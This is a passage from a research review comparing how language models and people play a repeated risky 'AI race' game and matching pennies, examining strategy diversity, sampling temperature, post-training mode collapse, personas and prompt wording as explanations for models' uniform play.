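| People | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 2.9 |
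| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.3% | 72.5% | 24.2% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2% | 59.2% | 26.7% | 0% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Equal mix of the nine models | 34.9% | 50.8% | 12.9% | 1.4% | 2.8 |

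Seven of the nine models are clearly less varied than people on this measure. GPT-5.6 Terra comes close to the human value, and GPT-5.4-nano slightly exceeds it, although much of GPT-5.4-nano's play may be random.

Most single models are less varied than the human sample, but an equal mix of all nine is as varied. The mix has a total entropy of 1.03, of which 0.62 is the average entropy within a model and 0.42 comes from differences between models (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Its strategies are still distributed differently from the human ones, with more than twice the human share of catch-up play and only a quarter of the human share of persisters.

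Claude Opus 5's effective number of 1.9 exaggerates its variety under fixed conditions. Its split of two thirds to one third is what would result if it always played one way at the 10% cap and another way at the two higher caps, in which case its effective number at any one cap would be 1. People's averages change little between caps, so switching between caps can't explain most of their variety. Measuring each cap separately would probably widen the gap between people and Opus 5.

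The archetypes could also hide some variety among the models. The archetypes come only from human play, so the method must assign any pattern found only in a model's play to the nearest human group.

### What predicts each model's choices

Two players can have the same Unsafe rate but respond to different things. For each population, Pham and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict choices after the first round. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

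The first five columns of the table give each factor's share of the predictive weight. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the forest ranks an Unsafe decision above a Safe one; guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of Unsafe decisions the forest predicts correctly and the share of Safe decisions it predicts correctly.

| Population | Own last move | Rival's last move | Gap in the race | Cap | Round | Ranking accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
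|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 48% | 14% | 12% | 20% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 4% | 44% | 16% | 33% | 82% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18% | 7% | 33% | 22% | 20% | 56% | 53% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5% | 15% | 23% | 35% | 23% | 95% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 16% | 7% | 13% | 40% | 24% | 94% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 14% | 34% | 27% | 17% | 9% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 43% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
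| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% | 10% | 96% | 92% |

The cap is the most important factor for Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which fits their falling Unsafe rates. For GPT-5-nano, the most important factor is the gap between the players, but the forest effectively failed to identify this model's rare Unsafe choices. The forest's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than always predicting Safe.

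Opus 5 appears to respond mainly to its rival only because it is playing a copy of itself. Both copies choose Unsafe at the 10% cap and Safe at 90%, so the rival's last move reveals the cap, and the forest can predict perfectly from either. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 43% as reciprocity.

Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model reported to match the human order of factors, with the rival's last move well ahead of the rest. The same problem may partly affect this result, because two copies of Sonnet 5 are also likely to act alike. Sonnet 5 is also far more regular than people. The forest predicted its choices almost perfectly, while human choices were hard to predict from anything in the race.

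GPT-5.4-nano was even harder to predict than people. Together with its many unassigned trajectories, this suggests that its moves vary but depend little on the state of the race. An agent that tosses a coin each round would produce a similar result, with high action entropy but only one policy, like population A in the earlier example.

Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, and winning models chose it about 20 points more often than losing ones. The similarity is weak evidence about how humans or models decide, because Unsafe moves a player forward faster, and that rule alone makes winners likely to have chosen it more often.

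### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 larger self-play races with the two nano models, ten for each combination of model, cap and group size. The two-player column in the table shows the average of the results reported above for the three caps.

| Model | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14.0% | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
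| GPT-5.4-nano | 54.7% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the group grew from three to five. The cap made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, whose rates stayed between 80% and 89% in all nine combinations of cap and group size.

Its largest change is a rise of about 30 points from two-player to three-player races. This comparison is only suggestive, because the study had no matched two-player condition for the larger races, and adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. If tied players split the prize equally, the cap below which mutual Unsafe play gives a higher payoff than mutual Safe play rises from 13% with two players to about 20% with three, 26% with four and 33% with five (own calculation). These values all lie between the tested caps of 10% and 60%, so at each tested cap the same outcome is better for the group at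 every size from two to five players. A change in which outcome is better for the group therefore can't explain the jump.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was further behind. It did so 19.7% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30.4% in the middle and 33.1% when it was alone in last place. This pattern can't have arisen just because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, since that would tend to make leaders the group that chose Unsafe more often. However, the researchers did not assign positions at random, and only 175 of the 2,700 decisions came from players alone in last place.

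For GPT-5.4-nano, the corresponding rates were 83.6%, 84.8% and 86.5%, so its position made almost no difference to how often it chose Unsafe. A model that chooses Unsafe this often has little room to vary its choices in response to the game.

### Changes in how the race is described

The rates also depend on the prompt, even when the rules stay the same. In half of 60 paired races, Pham and colleagues gave the players a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. The Unsafe rate was 60.8% with the card and 52.0% without it, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference developed later, as the players responded to earlier moves. Average payoffs were almost the same.

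Another test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with randomness in its answers turned off. The researchers embedded the same game in eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. In the technology story, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any cap. In the other stories, it chose Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time.

The stories changed Qwen's behavior only when P stood for Safe. Qwen had also failed most of the questions about the state of the race, so its constant Safe play is poor evidence of a cautious strategy. Similar tests on the seven main models would show whether their extreme policies are equally sensitive to wording.

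### Many people against many runs of one model

Each person raced only once, so the spread among the human players could come from people following different policies, from the same person choosing differently from one race to the next, or both.

Chance could explain much of the variation in people's Unsafe rates. The effect sizes reported by Fernández Domingos and Han imply that these rates have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points within a cap. If everyone had instead chosen Unsafe independently with a 58% probability in every round, their rates would still have had a standard deviation of about 19 points, because the races are short. If stable differences between people produced the rest of the variance, those differences would have a standard deviation of only about 14 points (own calculations).

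Chance also produces less variation when the average is near 0% or 100%. If an agent chose Unsafe at random 14% of the time, which is GPT-5-nano's average, its rate would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Part of the contrast between the wide spread of human rates and the narrow spread of model rates therefore comes from the models' extreme averages rather than a lack of different policies.

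One person who raced 60 times might also show little variety in strategy. In *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011), people played several prisoner's dilemmas at once over many rounds. In a typical round, 73% of them either cooperated in all their games or defected in all, and their rates of cooperation were stable over time. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in four countries, also found that people's willingness to cooperate was stable across settings and over time. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* found large differences between people across ten tasks, but considerable consistency within each person.

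These results weaken the claim that a model is less varied than a person, but they support the more practical claim that runs of one model are a poor substitute for a population, because much of a population's variety lies between its members. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this with survey questions. They gave two models descriptions of 14,000 real respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The variation across repeated runs of a model was only 12% of the variation among real people with the same description.

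Two other experiments found the same problem at a temperature of 1.0, a common setting for the randomness of a model's answers. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs captured only a fraction of the variation between people, even for models that came reasonably close to the human average. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". The model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only". The researchers conclude that repeated runs measure noise around one fixed judgment rather than the real differences in interpretation found between people.

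A fairer comparison treats each model as one individual. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, and counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote. Across 14 categories with suitable human data, the most popular answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The procedures differed because people had listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first answer.

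Classifying each model by its most frequent archetype in the race, as in the earlier vote count, puts five models in the aggressive-starter archetype and four in the cautious one. The effective number of archetypes is then 2.0, compared with 2.8 for people (own calculation). But each person's result comes from a single race and so includes chance variation, which a model's most frequent archetype leaves out. Drawing one random race from each model is closer to what the human participants did. The equal mix in the table represents this, and its value is also 2.8.

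Combining models has been less successful in tasks with more possible answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a word-production task and found that no single model or combination matched the full range of human variation. Models from different companies drew on largely the same words. Combining models may have worked better in the race because companies' models differ in how readily they take risks. Four broad archetypes may also be too few for people to show any additional variety.

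A direct test would have the same people play many races. In *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), each participant played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners and chose one of ten complete strategies before each game. Using this method in the AI race would separate differences between people from changes in one person's play. It would also reveal the policies themselves, if models chose from the same list and met the same mixture of opponents.

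No independent group seems to have repeated the race with language models, and the results may not apply to later releases. Parikh scored models in bits by how unusual their answers were among those of all the other models. Each additional bit means the answers were half as common on average. The score rose from 1.19 bits for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.98 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

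## Why a model may keep to one policy

Four things could keep a model to one policy: the way software samples words from the model's probabilities, the model's training, a failure to understand the game, and the wording of the prompt. They can also act together. Training and the prompt determine how strongly the model favours an action, a misunderstanding can make it favour the wrong one, and the sampling settings determine how often it plays the action it favours.

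The payoffs alone can explain some uniform play. At the 10% cap, for instance, "Always Unsafe" is a good reply to an opponent who also always plays Unsafe. But the payoffs can't explain why GPT-5-nano almost always plays Safe at that cap, or why Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite plays Unsafe 70% of the time at the 90% cap.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

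p(a) = exp(s(a)/T) / Σ exp(s(b)/T)

Here s(a) is the score of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens b. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only candidates are Safe and Unsafe, and Unsafe scores 3 points higher. The probability of Unsafe is then 1/(1 + exp(−3/T)). The last column of the table assumes the gap stays the same throughout a nine-round race (own calculations).

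| Temperature | Probability of Unsafe | Chance of nine Unsafe moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 98% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so even a tiny difference in scores produces an extreme policy. If Unsafe scores 0.1 higher than the other option, the model chooses it with a probability of 52.5% at temperature 1 but every time at temperature zero.

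Pham and colleagues don't report a temperature for their seven main models. At least some of the models probably ran at a temperature above zero, because they won and lost races against their own copies. At temperature zero, two copies with the same prompt and history would always make the same moves and tie.

The trajectories can't distinguish a strong preference for one move from a low sampling temperature, because both produce the same play. Gemini-3-Flash made about 186 decisions at the 10% cap and chose Unsafe every time. If the decisions were independent, the chance of a Safe move was probably below 1.6% each time. That is consistent with Unsafe scoring at least 4 higher than Safe at temperature 1, or at least 2 higher at temperature 0.5 (own calculation).

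Experiments with text suggest that raising the temperature restores only part of the missing variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, models answered open-ended questions at temperature 1.0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. At temperature 2.0, with a filter called min-p that removes very unlikely tokens, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

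This is a weak test of what sampling can do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas still exceed 0.8. Based on human ratings collected by min-p's developers, they also argue that min-p has no demonstrated benefit for diversity.

Sampling can make a model's tendency toward one action look like a fixed rule, but it doesn't determine which action that is, because the higher-scoring action is more likely at any temperature above zero.

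### How an early move can reinforce itself

An agent's earlier moves become part of its later prompts, and language models tend to continue patterns in text. Suppose a model starts with no preference, but each earlier Unsafe move in the prompt adds 1 point to the score of Unsafe and each Safe move subtracts 1. At temperature 1, it would then choose Unsafe again with probability 73% after one Unsafe move, 88% after two and 95% after three. About 60% of players would make the same choice in all of the first five rounds, compared with 6% if every choice were a coin toss (own calculation).

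Half of these uniform players would always choose Safe and half would always choose Unsafe. Self-reinforcement therefore makes each run more extreme, but it also makes the runs differ more from each other. In the race, however, most runs of a given model at a given cap favour the same choice. An early move could strengthen this tendency, but the model must already favour that choice in the first round.

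The amount of history in the prompt also matters. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, gave their agents the full record of play in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The race prompts contained the last round's moves and the current state of the race, so the agents had less of a pattern to continue.

Two of the race tests suggest that small differences grow during play. In the comparison with and without the card of immediate payoffs, most of the difference in Unsafe play arose after the first round. The other test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that played the race in eight different stories. When Pham and colleagues changed the story around a saved position and asked for a single move, the Unsafe rate differed from that of a plain description by at most 16.7 points. In complete races, the largest difference was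 34.0 points.

Pham and colleagues caution that these two figures are not directly interchangeable. The feedback in complete races also included the rival's moves, so neither test isolates the effect of a model's own history. Replaying the same position and changing only the player's last move would isolate that effect.

### What reward training does to a preference

A model first learns to predict text and then goes through post-training, which makes it more useful as an assistant. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reward training, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the model can move away from its starting point. The objective is

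average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. The quantity reward − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

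new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

When there are only two actions, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose that before training a model chooses Safe 60% of the time and Unsafe 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that Safe earns 1 point more reward. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by exp(5) ≈ 148, which raises them to about 223 to 1, or a 99.6% probability of choosing Safe.

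| Reward gap in favour of Safe | β | New probability of Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 91.7% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.997% |

If Unsafe earned the extra point instead, its probability would rise from 40% to 99.0% with β = 0.2. A large enough reward gap can thus reverse the original preference, and a smaller β makes the result more extreme.

A user can't easily undo this by raising the temperature, because the preference is now built into the model's scores. Lowering the preferred option's probability from 99.6% to 60% would take a temperature of about 13 (own calculation), which would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely.

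Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is to blame for mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the collapse is the correct solution to the penalised objective, not a failure of the training algorithm. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it.

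*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) even presents the penalty as a safeguard, because an action's probability can never fall to zero if it starts above zero. All three positions are compatible with the formula. In the example above, the model still chooses Unsafe about once in 220 decisions, but that choice would rarely appear in ten races.

Equal rewards should in theory preserve the original mixture. One reason they may not is that human raters tend to prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found answers more helpful if a model without post-training gave them a higher probability. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another.

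If the reward includes this bias, the formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.2, the power is 3.85, and a 60/40 preference becomes about 83/17 even though neither answer is better (own calculation). This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average likelihood per token, not from the probability of a whole answer.

The other reason is that a limited model may not be able to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested reward training on very simple models from eight random starting points. As the share of valid answers approached 100%, entropy fell towards zero in all eight cases. Other models of the same type came much closer to the target mixture but produced fewer valid answers.

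### Diversity before and after post-training

Zhang and colleagues measured how the diversity of generated poems changed during post-training of Tulu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Their diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between poems.

| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

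Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and has the same penalised objective as reward training. About 71% of the total loss of diversity had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning, so the reward formula can't explain most of it. Some of that early loss may have been useful, since models need this stage to follow instructions reliably.

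The alternatives remain in the model, however. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several poems with a probability for each, a method they call Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. The diversity may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 92.8% with the simpler request.

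Training a model with rewards on tasks with checkable answers can also narrow its behaviour. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which the trained model succeeds more often than before on a single attempt, but less often than before when it has many attempts. Extra attempts help only if they differ, so this pattern fits a loss of diversity.

But post-training doesn't always reduce diversity too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could be either too uniform or too varied compared with the target data, depending on the model and dataset. Fine-tuning could correct both errors. GPT-5.4-nano's scattered trajectories in the race show that a model can also vary without following a clear strategy.

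Similar training might also make different models alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues later asked 15 newer models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They point out that people have used this metaphor since antiquity, so without human answers to the same prompt, it is unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

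In the race, models from different companies did not converge on one policy, since their average Unsafe rates ranged from 17% to 83%. Training is a plausible reason why each model's play is narrow, but the evidence is indirect. These studies measured text or answers to questions, and none tracked a model's play in a competitive game across training stages.

### Whether the models understand the race

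A model that can't work out who is ahead, or what it would lose by choosing Unsafe again, may fall back on a simple rule such as "always choose Safe". Pham and colleagues tested this by putting 41 kinds of questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several wordings, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
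| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |
| All questions | 59.1% |

Qwen could recall the rules but could not apply them reliably over time. Some of its errors were in arithmetic, and it answered 52.1% of questions correctly without a calculator result in the prompt and 75.6% with one. A player with these weaknesses could make valid moves throughout a race without being able to estimate what those moves were likely to earn.

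However, Qwen is a small, older model and was not one of the seven that Pham and colleagues compared with people. Its mistakes show that valid moves are poor evidence of understanding, but GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 5 may not have made the same ones.

The main models' play only hints at whether they can calculate the cap's effect. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to the cap, as one might expect if they can't. Opus 5 switched completely between the lowest and highest caps, so it must have taken the cap into account somehow, but it could have used a rule of thumb about high and low risk without calculating an expected payoff.

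The card of immediate payoffs is a more direct test of whether missing arithmetic affects play. With the card, the Unsafe rate was almost nine percentage points higher, but the average payoff was slightly lower (42.2 points versus 42.8).

The card did not increase payoffs, as it should have if a lack of arithmetic had been causing mistakes that lowered them. But it also left out the hardest part of the calculation, which depends on the likely length of the race and the rival's next move. Since Unsafe always gives a higher payoff within a single round, the card may have drawn attention to that short-term advantage.

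Qwen may not have understood the game, which would be a more basic problem. In races where the letters P and Q replaced Safe and Unsafe, the story affected its choices only when P stood for Safe. A player who understood the game would have no reason to care which letter stood for Safe.

Pham and colleagues had decided to interpret these choices as strategy only if the model passed a comprehension test, and Qwen failed it. Qwen updated the state correctly in 12.5% of cases and calculated the final score correctly in 17.2%. The researchers also alternated the two codes between repetitions instead of using both in every matched set of races, so the effect of the code can't be fully separated from differences between repetitions.

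### Personas

The largest changes in play came from a persona prompt, a sentence that tells the model what kind of decision-maker to be. Pham and colleagues used six levels of risk attitude, adapted from the type of gamble the human participants had faced. The table shows how much the Unsafe rate rose from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking.

| Model | Increase in Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
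| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 62.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 points |

Each figure compares two groups of at least 330 players. The Unsafe rate rose at every step for five of the seven models. For the two nano models, it dipped by less than a point at the second level before rising. The same persona label had very different effects across models. GPT-5.6 Terra chose Unsafe least often of the seven models with the most cautious persona, but with the most risk-seeking one its rate was within 1.3 points of the highest.

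People's choice of gamble, by contrast, hardly predicted their Unsafe play. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the gamble measured a person's existing attitude to risk once, while the persona was an instruction in every race prompt. People might play very differently if an experimenter told them to act like someone who loves risk. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the persona as a strong instruction and not as evidence that a model has a stable attitude to risk.

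The sweep shows that a model can follow policies other than its narrow default. Firms that give the same checkpoint different personas could end up with agents that differ widely, but each agent could still be extreme. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 3% of the time with a cautious persona, 95% with a moderate one and 99% with a risk-seeking one (own calculation from the published groups). A mixture of these agents would be diverse, but each agent would vary little in its choices.

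Personas also changed how Unsafe play varied with position. In the next table, which covers the same larger races, "leading" includes players tied for the lead. An asterisk marks a rate based on fewer than 20 decisions.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, middle | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, middle | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
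| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.0%* |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 99.3% | 100.0%* | 100.0%* |

With no persona or a cautious one, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often when it was leading, but with a moderate or risk-seeking persona, it chose Unsafe most often when leading. Taken at face value, these results show that the moderate and risk-seeking personas reversed the model's reaction to falling behind.

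Pham and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to take the lead. Suppose some players choose Unsafe in 80% of rounds and others in 40%, whatever their position. The first group will usually move ahead because Unsafe is faster. Leaders will then have a higher Unsafe rate than trailing players, even though no one is reacting to their position. Copies of one model could differ in this way if choosing a move early makes a copy more likely to choose it again.

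This process can't explain the pattern GPT-5-nano showed without a persona, because that pattern is in the opposite direction. The persona left so little variation in GPT-5.4-nano's choices that position could hardly matter.

### Wording, language and the order of options

A model that favours whichever option is listed first may choose the same action every round without a strategic reason. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment by Herr and colleagues (2024) in which models played the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice. Reversing the order of the actions, or switching which label went with which payoffs, changed how often models chose each action. The size and direction of the bias depended on the model.

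The story around a game can affect a model's decisions too. Robinson and Burden (2025), also cited by Pham and colleagues, generated many versions of the prisoner's dilemma with the same underlying structure. Models' decisions changed substantially with the story's topic, characters and setting.

The language of the prompt can also affect the choice. Huynh and colleagues, who include many of the researchers behind the race study, ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They used the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" and avoided moral language. In some cases, changing the language affected play as much as changing the model. These are older models, and the size of the effect may differ in later ones.

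In the audit of Qwen, reversing the order of the possible answers made no difference in any of seven pairs of responses. Rephrasing the question changed the response in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of these changes affected whether the answer was correct. A model can therefore answer questions about the rules consistently and still make unstable choices in the game.

Changes in wording can also make open-ended text more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that asked the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas did not change reliably, and much of the gain may therefore have come from spreading answers more evenly over familiar ideas.

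Of the four explanations, the prompt has the strongest direct evidence in the race itself, because changing the persona had a large effect on the policy of every model tested. But this doesn't explain why different models follow such different policies when given the same prompt.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The researchers could start by asking each model for its first move many times at each cap, which removes the rival's behaviour and the model's own history from the comparison. They could then change one possible cause at a time.

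| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Vary only the temperature, and record the probabilities of Safe and Unsafe where the provider reveals them | Moderate probabilities at temperature 1 become near-certain choices at the original setting |
| Self-reinforcement | Replay the same position with only the player's own last move changed | Each action becomes more likely after the same action |
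| Post-training | Give the race to successive training stages of one model | The range of policies narrows from one stage to the next |
| Misunderstanding | Give the full audit to all seven models, and supply correct state updates and expected payoffs | Models with more errors change their play most and earn higher payoffs |
| Wording or label order | Use every combination of story, label and order at every cap | The choice follows a word or position in the list instead of the payoff |

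Models from early in training may fail to answer in the required format, so researchers testing them would have to separate strategic variety from invalid or confused responses. The expected payoff also depends on what the rival will do, so a fixed, disclosed opponent would make the correct answer clear. It would also prevent the rival's last move from revealing the cap, as the copy's last move did when Opus 5 played a copy of itself.

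The causes may also interact. For example, a risk-seeking persona might increase the score of Unsafe by the same amount at every temperature, but the model would switch from one action to the other much more abruptly at a low temperature. Testing personas at only one temperature would not show how much of that switch came from the instruction and how much from the sampling.

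## Games in which players must be unpredictable or differ from one another

Uniform play did little harm in parts of the AI race, because two copies of a model sometimes earned the most by making the same choice. It does more harm in other games. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who notices the pattern. When many agents share a limited resource, the whole group does worse if they all try to use it at once.

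### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* uses a version of matching pennies in which one prize is much larger than the others. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right at the same time.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

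No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always gains by switching. In equilibrium, each player must therefore randomize so that the other has the same expected payoff from either action. Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left.

- Column expects 200 − 100p from Left and 100 + 100p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2.
- Row expects 100 + 700q from Top and 200 − 100q from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/8.

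The $800 prize is one of Row's payoffs, but its size changes only Column's equilibrium probability. Row should play Top half the time however large the prize is.

Suppose Row always plays Top in the hope of winning the big prize. A Column player who notices will always play Right and earn $200 a round, compared with $150 in equilibrium. Row will then earn $100 a round instead of $187.50 and never win the prize (own calculation).

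### What six models chose

Foster tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. He also tested three commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which he calls frontier models although they are not their companies' largest.

Each model played both roles, with Row's top prize at two, four or eight times the base prize. Every decision was a single play in a new conversation, and no money changed hands. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters, in every order, and contained no instruction to randomise. In one condition, the models could use a tool to generate a random number between 0 and 1.

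The first four result columns show the choices the models made at the largest prize after reasoning through the problem. The last two show how much a well-informed rival could earn above the equilibrium payoff, averaged over all prizes and both roles.

| Player | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, no tool | Left, with tool | Rival's gain, no tool | Rival's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
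| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

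Without the tool, every model chose Top at least 95% of the time. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratios, where 96% chose Top.

At the smallest prize, both players' equilibrium probabilities are one half, and all six models chose Top in 49% to 50% of their answers as Row. An average near one half can still come from a fixed rule. Gemma 4 chose the first action on the list in all 1,440 answers, so its average was 50% only because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts.

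### Working out the probabilities and acting on them

Foster read a random sample of the models' reasoning to see whether they played badly because they couldn't work out the equilibrium or because they couldn't act on it. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium correctly in all 28 of their sampled answers, and Haiku stated its own probability correctly in 17 of 20, but the models then argued for a single action.

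In some answers, for example, a model playing Column chose Right because that action had the larger equilibrium probability. In others, the model noted that both actions would earn Column the same amount and chose Left because it gave the two players more in total.

This reasoning is defensible for a single decision, because if Row mixes equally, Column loses nothing by choosing either action. Repetition makes it risky, because a rival who has seen enough of a model's decisions can predict the next one, even if another copy makes it.

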